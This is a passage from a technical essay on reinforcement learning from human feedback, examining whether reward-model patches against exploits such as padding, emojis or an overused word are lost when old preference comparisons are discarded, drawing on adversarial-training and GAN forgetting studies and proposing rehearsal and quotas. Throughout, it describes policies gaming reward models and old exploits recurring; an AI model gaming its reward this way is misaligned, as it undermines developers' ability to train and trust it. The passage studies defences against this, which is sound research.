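Accumulation was already ahead in round two, which is hard to explain by retained patches. The round-two comparisons cover the first trained policy's responses, so they contain whatever evidence there is against its exploits. Latest-only retraining uses all of these comparisons and discards only those of the starting model's responses. It cannot lose a round-two patch until round three. The early advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the larger amount of data or the wider range of responses.

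The larger amount of data could plausibly explain the advantage of accumulation. Wolf and colleagues connect their result to an earlier finding that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation. Because they fixed the number of passes, accumulation also gave the reward model four times as many updates by round four. Collecting 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy would have shown how much of the advantage comes from volume, but they did not do this.

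The equal-sized sample also controls for volume, by replacing 750 of the new comparisons used in latest-only retraining with 750 old ones. If old comparisons were worthless, losing three quarters of the new data should have hurt. The sample instead did slightly better, so an old comparison seems to have been about as useful as a new one, on average. The gold score can't show whether the old comparisons helped by preserving learned penalties or by teaching general lessons about good answers. One side of the comparison had four seeds, so the small difference could also be noise.

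The mean gold score is an insensitive measure of whether a patched exploit has returned. If padding returns in 30% of answers and lowers the score of each by 0.2 points, the mean falls by only 0.06, which a modest improvement elsewhere would hide. The gold model might also score padded answers higher, in which case the mean would rise.

Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of each reward model's scores with the gold model's, after putting both on the same scale. Under latest-only retraining, the two distributions stayed close throughout round four. This is some evidence that the reward model was generally accurate, but two models can have the same distribution of scores while giving high scores to different answers.

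Testing each reward model on every earlier batch is more informative. Nie and colleagues did this for Meta's character models, starting each reward model from the same Llama weights. Adding October's comparisons lowered accuracy on September's recorded conversations by one percentage point, and adding November's raised it by 1.7 points. On data from annotators' live chats with the characters, the September reward model scored 60.8% on its own month and between 50% and 51.3% on the next three batches, the latter about the same as guessing. To detect a lost penalty, a developer would also have to measure accuracy separately on comparisons where the responses differ in their use of the exploit.

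### Old reward models and old policies

A developer can also keep the old reward models instead of the old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their weights into a single model, and taking the lowest score any of them gave. With 70 million parameters, both kinds of averaging did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved considerably, and by round four they came close to accumulation.

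Taking the lowest score across the reward models should help preserve a patch, because an old model that still penalises padding can keep the score down after the newest model has lost the penalty. The improvement at the larger size is consistent with this, but the gold scores can't show whether it happened for this reason or because several decent reward models make fewer mistakes than one.

Resetting the policy to the starting model each round was the most robust choice. The researchers compared this with continuing from the previous round's policy, using equal-sized samples of old and new comparisons for both. The reset policies improved every round, while the continued ones overoptimised early and never recovered, with an average gold score that did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. A compromise, which moved the starting weights part of the way towards the last policy's, improved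 steadily, particularly with larger reward models, but the worst runs still did not recover.

A patched policy keeps its habit of writing concisely, which was the earlier argument for continuing from it, but it also keeps every exploit that nobody has patched. A developer who resets to remove those exploits has to rely entirely on the reward model to suppress the old ones, so the choice of comparisons matters more.

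### Continuing from old reward-model weights

Every reward model in these experiments began from a base checkpoint, so none of them could forget in the strict sense. *FLoRA* (2025) describes a case where training continued from old weights. The researchers took a reward model that had learned to score a robot's attempts to close a drawer and fine-tuned it on a small set of new preferences about the style of movement. The fine-tuned model gave high rewards in only a narrow region, and a policy trained against it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting and attribute it to overfitting to the new preferences.

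That failure is much broader than a lost patch, because the reward model became worse at its main task. It is also an extreme case, because preference datasets for adapting robots often contain only a few hundred to a few thousand queries, and a language reward model starts with far more general knowledge.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a better result with language models in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. They repeatedly updated an existing reward model without collecting new judgements. Each comparison paired a response from the newly trained policy with one from the previous policy, and they assumed that the newer response was better. The updated reward model matched GPT-4o on RewardBench, a general test of reward-model accuracy, so continuing to train on new comparisons need not reduce overall accuracy.

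However, these automatic labels could undermine a patch. If the policy starts padding again, the newer response in each pair will be the padded one, and the labels will train the reward model to favour padding. Shi and colleagues filter out pairs in which the old reward model strongly prefers the older response. This would catch the padded responses while that model still penalised padding, but not once the penalty was gone. The final policy's answers on one benchmark were about 15% longer than the original model's, although extra length isn't necessarily padding.

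### Adding comparisons against known exploits

Baldo and colleagues' retraining experiment, described earlier, instead kept all the old data and added a patch of about 15,000 comparisons. Test accuracy barely changed, and the next policy still exploited the reward model.

How they built the patch may explain part of this. The preferred replies had to show none of the 20 known exploits and score above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. The patch labels therefore came from an AI judge and the original reward model, whereas the original labels derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. Requiring a high score helped ensure that the preferred replies were good, but it probably also selected many pairs that the original model already ranked correctly, which would add little new information. When a rejected reply showed several exploits, the reward model could not learn from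 that pair alone which of them mattered.

The tiny change in accuracy is weak evidence of whether the patch worked, because accuracy is averaged over the whole test set. If 2% of the test comparisons depended on a patched exploit, getting all of them right instead of half would raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

Although the exploits in the second run were mostly new, at least six of the 15 on the list closely resemble old ones. The policy again asked several questions at once, restated the patient's words before asking a question, offered menus of options and lectured on the clinical reasons for a suggestion. The researchers discarded no data, so that cannot be why these behaviours appeared again. The patch may have been too weak to stop them, or the policy may have used them much less often than before. The list does not show how often each behaviour occurred.

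The experiment also has no version trained on the 15,000 patch comparisons without the original data, and none trained on the original data plus 15,000 ordinary comparisons, so it can't separate the effects of the old data, the patch and the extra volume.

### One behaviour over five rounds

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) comes closest to tracking a named exploit. The researchers planted one habit, using the word "AI", and followed it through five rounds with accumulated comparisons. When a prompt contained the words "can you", their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a good response full of the word "AI" about half the time, and otherwise a poor response without it.

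GPT-4.1, acting as the rater, preferred the version without the word "AI" in 79% of closely matched pairs. But the responses containing "AI" were better in other ways, so GPT-4.1 usually chose them, and the reward model learned to favour the word itself. One round of reinforcement learning raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to 100%.

In each later round, Hahm and colleagues collected comparisons on 2,560 new prompts from the best policy of the previous round, added them to the existing data, and trained a new reward model. They then restarted policy training from the initial model. The habit spread just as fast in rounds two and three, more slowly in round four, and much less in round five. Response quality also improved more slowly by then.

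Based on the published percentages, about 97% of the new comparisons in round two had "AI" in both responses, because the policy always used the word. These comparisons therefore held almost no information about whether using it was preferred. New comparisons collected after a patch would be similarly uninformative about padding, but because the patched policy would never pad. The comparisons that favoured "AI" remained in the data, with about 2,100 in round one and 2,600 in round five, against fewer than ten that penalised it. Their share fell from 41% to 17% because the total grew.

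Hahm and colleagues attribute the weaker bias to that falling share. The new pairs may instead have taught the reward model to recognise quality separately from the word, since both responses contained the word and one was still better. Either way, comparisons between responses that do not differ in a behaviour seem able to change how strongly a reward model favours it. If the same holds for a penalty, such comparisons would further dilute old patches when new data is added to the old.

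The experiments did not include a version that used only the latest preference data. That version might well have done better here, because it would have discarded most of the comparisons that created the bias.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers mixed pairs favouring "AI" into an ordinary preference dataset and selected the highest-scoring of several responses. The bias grew when these pairs made up 5% of the data, but not at 3%. A patch might have a similar threshold, though not necessarily at the same percentage.

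### An experiment to settle the question

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to track a named exploit that was successfully patched and then returned after the patch's comparisons were discarded. In the closest case, Baldo and colleagues used written penalties and had to restore one against overlong stories after it lapsed, but those penalties are outside the reward model. A decisive experiment would need to control the patch directly.

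The researchers would first choose an exploit that a program can detect and remove, such as an opening "Okay" or heavy use of emojis. It should be rare in the starting model's responses. The reward model must also give it high scores by default, or losing the patch would make no difference. To check this, the researchers would train a reward model on comparisons in which the two responses never differ in the exploit, and see whether it still scores the exploit highly.

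All runs would share the first two rounds, in which the policy finds the exploit and a patch suppresses it. Suppose each round supplies 1,000 comparisons, and 200 of the round-two comparisons form the patch. The runs would split in round three as follows.

| Version | Reward-model data in round three | Patch included? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest-only | 1,000 new comparisons | No |
| Latest-only, more data | 3,000 new comparisons | No |
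| Latest-only plus patch | 800 new comparisons and the 200 patch comparisons | Yes |
| Accumulation | All 3,000 comparisons from three rounds | Yes |
| Accumulation without patch | The same, with 200 other round-two comparisons in place of the patch | No |

Every version should receive the same number of training updates, so accumulation does not benefit from longer training. If the missing patch causes the exploit to return, the exploit will reappear in the three versions without the patch but not in the other two. If it returns only under ordinary latest-only retraining, the cause is more likely a lack of data. If it returns in all five versions, the patch was too weak.

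The researchers should run each version with both reinitialised and warm-started reward models. If the exploit returned only with reinitialised models, that would mean the old weights had been enough to preserve the penalty. If it also returned with warm-started models, later training had probably erased the penalty. Several further rounds would show whether the exploit returns in cycles. They would also test dilution, because the patch's share of the accumulated data would fall from 6.7% in round three to 3.3% in round six.

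One of the two most important measurements is the reward model's average score difference on a fixed set of response pairs that differ only in the exploit, which shows how much the model penalizes the exploit. Human labels for these pairs should come from several people who agree. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on labels from single annotators, accuracy seemed to stay at about 59% after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%.

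The other measurement is how often the policy uses the exploit, and how many updates pass before the exploit becomes common again. This can't replace the first measurement, because a behavior can spread without a faulty reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, but the policy's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was imitating earlier turns in the conversations. Hahm and colleagues tested four independent reward models, which preferred the version without "AI" in 70% to 87% of matched pairs. Selecting responses by these models' scores still made the word more common, because the responses that contained it were better overall. A control run should therefore remove the exploit from responses before scoring, to show how much it spreads when the reward model doesn't score it.

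Eight seeds per version would be enough to detect a large effect. If the exploit returned in six of eight runs without the patch and one of eight with it, chance would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time. With four seeds per version, chance would produce a difference as large as three returns against none about 14% of the time.

The experiments would need a modest amount of computing at the scale Wolf and colleagues used. Each of their four-round runs took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, plus 18 hours for scoring by the gold model. Five versions with two kinds of reward model and eight seeds would make 80 runs, or about 4,200 processor-hours before subtracting any time saved by sharing rounds. The extra rounds and control runs would add to that. Models this small may also not behave like those developers release. If the responses from the original runs still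 exist, a first step that needs less computing would be to count features such as length and lists in each round, and see whether any of them disappeared and came back under latest-only retraining.

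## Forgetting of earlier attacks in adversarial training

Researchers who defend image classifiers already run experiments much like this one. They train a classifier against one specific attack, train it further against another, and then measure how well it still resists the first.

An adversarial attack alters an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Adversarial training defends against the attack by training the classifier on altered images with their correct labels. For an image x with label y, the attack looks for the change δ that most increases the classifier's loss L, within a size limit ε. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights θ to reduce that worst-case loss:

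minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε.

An attack here corresponds to a reward exploit, and training against it to a patch. The classifier's accuracy on images altered by that attack measures how well the patch is working.

### Two attacks, one after the other

In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) trained a classifier on one attack, then on another, and tested it again on the first. They mainly used two attacks, FGSM and PGD. FGSM, which is easier to resist, alters an image in a single step. PGD takes many smaller steps, with 10 for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 40 for the handwritten digits in MNIST.

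They compared several methods, including plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the second attack, and joint training, which uses both attacks together. Their own method, AIR, needs no data from the first attack. It keeps a copy of the old classifier and trains the new one to match the copy's outputs on distorted and blended versions of the new images. The table shows accuracy on the first attack after training on the second.

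| Dataset and order of attacks | Plain fine-tuning | AIR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD then FGSM | 2.6% | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, FGSM then PGD | 96.5% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD then FGSM | 17.1% | 43.0% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM then PGD | 34.9% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD then FGSM | 20.9% | 23.4% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM then PGD | 24.1% | 27.6% | 35.3% |

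Classifiers that had just finished plain training on PGD scored 90% to 95% against it on MNIST and 35% to 46% on CIFAR-10. Further training on FGSM therefore removed nearly all of the protection on MNIST and at least half of it on CIFAR-10. The order mattered a great deal on MNIST, where a classifier that learned FGSM first and PGD second kept its resistance to FGSM. On CIFAR-100, training on FGSM did not visibly reduce resistance to PGD, which was only 17% to 19% to begin with.

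Zhou and Hua suggest that a classifier overfits when training moves from a hard attack to an easy one. On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning on FGSM raised accuracy against FGSM to 60%, compared with 50% under joint training, but the classifier lost most of its protection against the older attack. A developer who tested only against FGSM, the newer attack, would have chosen the fine-tuned classifier over the jointly trained one.

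Forgetting also occurred between two strengths of the same attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on strong PGD and then on weak PGD scored 10.9% against the strong version, while one trained on both at once scored 36.6%. By analogy, a patch against mild padding might weaken an earlier patch against severe padding, so a developer should test against both kinds of padding.

AIR's success without old data may be hard to repeat with reward models. The old and new attacks both make small changes to the same photographs, so the old classifier's outputs on distorted new images still carry information about the old attack. Concise and padded answers differ by more than a small change, so an old reward model's scores on concise answers may reveal little about how it scored padding.

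### Four attacks in sequence

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against four attacks in sequence. The first changes the pixels by a limited total amount (ℓ2), the second warps the image slightly (StAdv), the third changes each pixel by a limited amount (ℓ∞), and the fourth shifts the colours (ReColor). They trained for 100 passes through the data on the first attack and 10 on each later one.

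Their remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss. It penalises the largest distance an attack can move the classifier's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible label. When the researchers trained only on the newest attack, switching training from ℓ2 attacks to warping attacks reduced accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the regulariser, accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.8% to 62.2%.

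They also tried sampling from all known attacks, favoring those the classifier handled badly. The next table tracks accuracy against warping, which was added to training at the second stage.

| Newest attack | Newest only | Newest only, regularised | All known attacks | All known attacks, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 2.1% | 48.2% | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| Warping | 54.5% | 61.5% | 54.3% | 65.1% |
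| ℓ∞ | 11.2% | 47.3% | 48.1% | 61.6% |
| Colour shift | 3.9% | 25.8% | 44.8% | 58.5% |

After two further attacks, training on the newest attack alone had removed almost all the protection against warping. Returning to old attacks preserved more of it than the regulariser did, and combining the two worked best. The regulariser may mainly have improved general robustness, since the regularised classifier was 48.2% accurate against warping before it had trained on warping. Two stages later, without a return to the old attacks, its accuracy was 47.3%, so almost none of the gain from training on warping remained.

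Lost protection sometimes came back without any training on the old attack. Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell to 45.5% after training on warping, then rose to 70.5% after training on ℓ∞, a closely related attack. Similarly, patching a reward model against repetition might restore some of its earlier penalty for padding. A developer who saw the penalty recover could wrongly conclude that the old comparisons were never needed.

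Dai and colleagues justify the regulariser with a bound on the difference between a classifier's average losses under two attacks, L₁ and L₂. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · average(d₁ + d₂) + M₂ √(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)).

For each of n sampled images, d₁ and d₂ are the farthest the two attacks can move the logits. M₁ limits how quickly the loss can change with the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The last term accounts for sampling error and is small for a large dataset. If neither attack can move the logits far, the classifier can't do much worse against one than against the other.

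The bound needs both distances to be small, but training on the newest attack alone applies the regulariser only to that attack. Nothing directly stops the distance for an older attack from growing again. This may be why accuracy against warping kept falling even with the regulariser.

Averaging accuracy over the four attacks hides much of the damage. After the last stage, the unregularised classifier that trained only on the newest attack averaged 42.3%, but it withstood all four attacks on only 2.5% of images. Sampling from all known attacks raised that share to 29.4%, and adding the regulariser raised it to 34.9%. Training a classifier from scratch on the most damaging of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole regularised sequence.

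Forgetting of earlier attacks remains an unsolved problem. Dai and colleagues found that training from scratch beat their method on two other datasets. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) lists forgetting as an obstacle to lasting protection and proposes combining specialised parts of a network to deal with changing attacks.

### Differences between image attacks and reward exploits

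An image attack leaves the correct label unchanged (a slightly warped photograph of a cat still shows a cat), so training on old attacks never teaches the classifier a wrong answer. Old preference comparisons, however, may contain labels that work against a patch, because raters can misjudge padded answers or change their standards.

The defender also wants a padded answer to lower a reward model's score, whereas an altered input should leave a classifier's logits unchanged. If a developer applied the same regulariser to pairs of padded and concise answers, it would pull their scores together and weaken the penalty on padding. This might still be useful if the reward model had started to score padded answers higher, but it would not restore the penalty that the patch introduced.

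Old attacks are also easier to reproduce for training than old reward exploits. The defender keeps the attack procedure and can run it against the current classifier at any point in training. Stored preference comparisons, by contrast, contain only the padded answers that an earlier policy wrote. A developer could ask a language model to pad new answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but would still have to decide whether each padded version was worse.

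These experiments use a fixed procedure to test every attack, whether or not an attacker would choose it, but a policy tends towards whatever earns the most reward. The share of images on which a classifier withstands every attack is therefore a better guide to a reward model's exposure than the classifier's average accuracy across attacks.

These experiments continued training from the previous classifier's weights, so they apply most directly to warm-started reward models. They show that a model can lose a fix even when it starts from the old weights and every new example is labeled correctly. The percentages are unlikely to carry over, because the classifiers trained for many passes on large numbers of altered images, while a reward model may train on each comparison only once.

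### Discriminators that forget old fakes

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) offer a closer parallel, because both sides learn. A discriminator learns to tell real examples, usually images, from fakes made by a generator, and the generator learns to make fakes that the discriminator scores as real. The discriminator therefore trains the generator much as a reward model trains a policy. Most GANs update the discriminator using only the generator's current fakes, not earlier ones.

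Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, tested whether discriminators forget old fakes. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved 70,000 fakes at regular intervals. They then trained a fresh discriminator on one set after another, always alongside real digits. After each new set, the discriminator became much worse at recognising the previous fakes. Penalising changes to the weights that had mattered for earlier sets reduced this forgetting but did not prevent it.

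A generator can exploit this forgetting. In a simple test with eight clusters of real points arranged in a circle, the generator produced points near one cluster until the discriminator learned to classify them as fake, then moved to another. It eventually went round the circle and returned to the first cluster. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) saw the same rotation in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*. Their discriminator at step 3,500 classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real.

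The researchers explain the loop with a tiny GAN in which every example is a point on a line. Suppose the real example is at 0 and the current fake is at +1. A discriminator that sees only these two does best by giving lower scores to points further right, so −1 scores higher than the real example. The generator then moves its fake left, past 0. Once the fake is at −1, retraining makes the discriminator give higher scores to points further right, so +1 scores well again. When the researchers added one old fake from the other side of 0, the discriminator learned to give its highest score at 0, and the new fakes stayed close to it.

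Answer length could behave in the same way. Suppose the latest comparisons contain only padded answers and better, shorter ones, and the reward model learns that shorter is always better. The policy becomes curt, so the next comparisons contain only curt answers and better, longer ones. A reward model retrained on only these comparisons learns that longer is better. The new data thus favour padding, whereas in the earlier examples they only fail to penalise it. A reward model trained on both rounds would learn that the best length lies in between, provided it can represent such a preference.

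How much a discriminator forgets depends on its design and the data. Thanh-Tung and Tran found less forgetting in a convolutional network, a type designed for images, when it trained on photographs of faces. The same design did poorly on the more varied images in CIFAR-10. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018) measured how much a discriminator's internal representation revealed about the type of object in an image. This information increased during training and then declined, and the decline coincided with instability. Adding a second training task prevented the decline.

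Better results from a GAN are weaker evidence about memory than direct tests on old fakes. In the eight-cluster test, the weight-protecting penalty used by Liang and colleagues raised a score for quality and variety from 2.8 to 7.7, close to the 7.9 expected for real data. But an ordinary penalty on large weights, which stores nothing about old fakes, raised the score to 6.0, so some of the benefit probably came from steadier training in general.

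### A buffer of past images

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, describe how old faults can return and give a simple remedy. They trained a network called a refiner to add realism to computer-generated pictures of eyes, each with a known gaze direction. A discriminator trained only on the latest refined images could forget an old visual artifact, and the refiner could then reintroduce it.

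The researchers stored past refined images in a fixed-size buffer. Half of the refined images in each discriminator update came from the current refiner and half from the buffer. To measure the benefit, they trained another network on the refined images to estimate gaze direction, then tested it on real photographs. The average error was 12.2 degrees without the buffer and 7.8 degrees with it.

The same kind of network had an error of 11.2 degrees when it trained on the unrefined images. Refining the images without the buffer therefore made them less useful for training. It also left obvious artifacts around the corners of the eyes, which the buffer prevented. The researchers did not count how often each artifact disappeared and returned, so the result is stronger evidence that the buffer helps than that artifacts recur in a cycle.

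After each update, new images replace randomly chosen old ones in this buffer. If an update replaces 1% of the buffer, about 37% of the images from a given moment remain after 100 updates, and less than 1% remain after 500. Preference data for a patch, if stored this way, would also gradually be lost unless the developer protected it from replacement.

Thanh-Tung and Tran object that storing old fakes is inefficient for complex data, because the number needed to represent a past distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The data for a patch only needs to represent one known behaviour, not everything an old policy could write. InternLM2's developers largely fixed individual weaknesses with 20 to 100 preference pairs. The objection matters more for exploits that nobody has identified, since the developer doesn't know which old responses to keep.

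Old data is also unusually safe to reuse when training a discriminator. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that every image the refiner has ever made is a fake. The labels on those images therefore never go out of date, whereas preference labels can. The discriminator also learns to detect any difference between fakes and real examples, whether or not people mind it, while a reward model has to learn which differences matter to people. For example, a padded answer can still deserve to win because the alternative is wrong.

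### Learned judges for language models

Similar methods now train language models. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used a single Qwen model as both policy and critic. The policy answered a question, and the critic compared that answer with an expert's, then either labeled one of them as the expert's or declared a tie. The policy earned its full reward when the critic chose the policy's answer, and a smaller reward for a tie.

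The researchers found that the policy could cycle through a fixed set of tricks as the critic forgot them. They therefore took half of the critic's examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. On a mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with this store and 35.4% without it. The original model scored 29.6%, so removing the old answers roughly halved the improvement. No other component they removed made a larger difference.

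Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 training steps, and the critic eventually labeled almost everything a tie. This is the closest evidence from language models that forgetting in a learned judge lets old exploits return, but it consists mainly of the swings in reward rather than a count of how often each exploit came back. The policy and critic also shared weights, so the critic's failure may have directly damaged the policy's mathematical ability.

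*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a similar store of good and bad reasoning from earlier iterations and trains its discriminator on it, one of three measures to stabilise training. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) retrains a discriminator continuously alongside the policy. The reward is a checker's verdict multiplied by the discriminator's estimate that a human wrote the answer. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model made little use of the flaw, whereas a model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit it. This result shows that a discriminator can help suppress an exploit during training, but it does not show whether the discriminator would still recognise the exploit after the model had stopped using it.

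Keeping old answers did not remove every oscillation. When Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poetry, the policy's and critic's rewards and the score on separate test prompts still rose and fell, although the overall trend was upwards. The researchers leave open whether the model was moving between equally good styles or training was unstable. Poetry, like most of what raters compare, lacks the definite answers that can settle the matter for mathematics problems.

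## Keeping old penalties by rehearsal, regularisation or old reward models

Cai and colleagues' reuse of stored past answers is a form of rehearsal, which means mixing old examples into new training data so that a network does not forget them. Anthony Robins compared several versions in a 1995 paper, *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal*, and found that his networks remembered old items better when he kept drawing fresh random selections of them than when he repeated only the most recent ones. He also proposed pseudorehearsal for cases where the old items are gone. The trainer feeds random inputs to the old network, records its outputs, and uses these pairs in place of the lost data.

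To use rehearsal with a reward model, the developer has to decide which comparisons to keep and how often to use them.

### Choosing which comparisons to keep

Reservoir sampling keeps a fixed number of comparisons that is always a fair sample of everything collected so far. With room for 3,000 comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Store the first 3,000 comparisons.
2. When comparison number n arrives, draw a random whole number from 1 to n.
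3. If the number is 3,000 or less, put the new comparison in that slot and delete the one already there. Otherwise, discard the new comparison.

After n comparisons, each one has probability 3,000/n of being in the buffer. The newest is added with that probability. Each older one was in the buffer before the latest step with probability 3,000/(n − 1) and remains after it with probability (n − 1)/n, and these multiply to 3,000/n.

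Old patches therefore fade much more slowly than in Shrivastava and colleagues' buffer of refined images, where the share of old items falls exponentially. Of a patch of 100 comparisons, about 30 remain after 10,000 comparisons have arrived and about three after 100,000. A patch of 20 comparisons, the smallest size that InternLM2's developers found useful, has a 54% chance of being gone entirely after 100,000.

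A quota avoids this by reserving slots for each known exploit. With 200 slots for each of 20 exploits, the developer stores 4,000 patch comparisons however much other data arrives. The choice of comparisons for each slot also matters. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of choosing old data, keeping its share of the training mixture the same. The method that covered a wider range of facts led to noticeably less forgetting. A quota for padding should therefore presumably include repetition, disclaimers and needless examples, on many kinds of prompt.

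Quotas protect only the exploits that somebody has identified. A general reservoir alongside them gives some protection against the rest.

### How much old data is enough

The best measurements come from language models trained further on new text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, such as emails and mathematics problems. Over 1,500 runs, they varied the share of original pretraining data in the mixture from 0 to 5%. A 1% share prevented most of the forgetting and had little effect on how well the models learned the new text.

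They fitted a formula to the results:

increase in loss on the old data = A · Dᵇ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵃ + E.

D is the amount of new text, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of old data, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Adding old data has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger. For computer code, B is 1,512, so a 1% share is equivalent to a model about 16 times the size and divides the first term by about 5.5. Old data helped most where the new text differed most from the pretraining data. A 1% share divides the first term by about 28 for mathematics problems, but only by about 2 for Wikipedia articles, which are more like the pretraining data.

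Larger shares of old data can help further, with diminishing returns. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model with 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German. The model's average loss across the three languages was 1.47 with no old data, 1.08 with 25% old data and 0.97 with 50%.

The benefit of rehearsal also depends on the sequence of training. In *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026), rehearsal raised average accuracy from about 62% to 90% when a model learned English, French and then Spanish. When the later languages were Thai and Korean, accuracy was already 89% without rehearsal and rose by only about one point with it.

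Replaying old data can help a model learn new material rather than slow it down. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing in some general text improved performance on the target task by as much as having 1.87 times the target data for following instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) measured memory of rewards more directly, in a reinforcement learning system that learned several tasks in turn and had a component for predicting reward. With continued rehearsal, this component's ability to tell successful moments from unrewarded ones on an old task ended at 99% to 106% of its original level in three runs, although the experimenters had expected it to forget selectively. Without rehearsal, later training completely overwrote the system's internal representations.

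None of these studies tracked a penalty as narrow as one on padding, so 1% is not a safe rule for patches. Bethune and colleagues drew their 1% from everything the model had learned, and a random 1% of old preference data might contain no padded answers. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adds old data when a model's loss on stored examples rises above its original level, and notes that the method can react only to forgetting that shows up on those examples. A developer using it to protect a padding penalty would have to store pairs that differ in padding.

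### When a patch becomes diluted

A patch of 1,000 comparisons makes up 10% of a pool of 10,000 and 1% of a pool of 100,000. If the developer trains on random batches of 512, the average batch contains 51 patch comparisons in the first case and about five in the second. If the patch has only 100 comparisons in the larger pool, 60% of batches contain none of them.

In the earlier patch data, padded answers win 12% of the time. With this data, training the simplified reward model fully gives a padding weight of about −2 in either pool, unless the loss also includes a term that keeps weights small.

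Real training stops sooner. The table shows where the padding weight ends up if it starts at +0.5 and, for simplicity, each step moves it by exactly the average gradient of the batch.

| Training | Steps | Patch comparisons per batch | Final padding weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through 10,000 comparisons | 20 | 51 | −0.28 |
| One pass through 100,000 comparisons | 195 | 5 | −0.28 |
| 20 steps on the pool of 100,000 | 20 | 5 | +0.40 |
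| One pass's worth of steps on the pool of 100,000, with a 10% quota | 195 | 51 | −1.8 |

A single full pass uses each patch comparison once, so the patch has the same total effect in both pools and falls well short of −2 in both. Dilution does the most harm when the developer also limits the number of steps, as in the third row, where the reward model still rewards padding. The quota in the last row uses each patch comparison about ten times and recovers most of the penalty. Giving the patch comparisons ten times the weight in the loss would have a similar average effect, although a batch with five heavily weighted examples is noisier than one with 51 ordinary ones.

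The developer doesn't need the whole history for this. A training set of the newest 10,000 comparisons plus 4,000 from the quotas is about a seventh the size of the full pool.

A quota can also be too large for its patch. If a 20-pair patch had to fill a tenth of every batch, each pair would appear about 500 times over those 195 steps. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of old text, the model overfitted the few passages it kept seeing in long training runs, and its loss on other old text rose. For a small patch, it would be better to use a smaller quota or create more pairs. The patch also needs some comparisons in which the longer answer is rightly preferred, because a heavily weighted set that always favours the shorter one could make the reward model penalise useful detail.

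Some training methods adjust the emphasis automatically. In the runs that returned to old attacks, Dai and colleagues chose each attack with a probability proportional to the classifier's recent loss on it. A developer could similarly divide patch slots in proportion to the reward model's error rate on each patch. If the error rates were 30% on padding pairs, 20% on flattery and 10% on emojis, these exploits would receive half, a third and a sixth of the slots.

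The *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes a loss function with a related effect. If the reward model gives the correct outcome a probability P above one half, the function multiplies that comparison's loss by (1 − 2(P − ½))². A padding pair that the model predicts correctly with 88% confidence gets a weight of about 0.06. If the penalty disappears and P drops below one half, the weight returns to 1. Mislabelled comparisons also get full weight, because the reward model seems to predict them wrongly too.

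Old comparisons can also limit new updates without being training examples themselves. At each step, the developers of *HPSv3++* calculated one gradient from new comparisons, g_new, and another from a batch of old ones, g_old. If the two conflicted, so that their inner product was negative, they replaced the new gradient with

g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) g_old.

This removes the part of the update that would, to a first approximation, increase the loss on the old batch. It requires one extra forward and backward pass per step. But it protects only what the old batch contains. If one in a thousand old comparisons is a padding pair, most batches of a few hundred will contain none, so this method also needs quotas.

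### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old comparisons once the developer has finished training on them. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced the method and compares it to attaching springs that pull a network's weights back towards their old values. As *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) sets it out, training minimises

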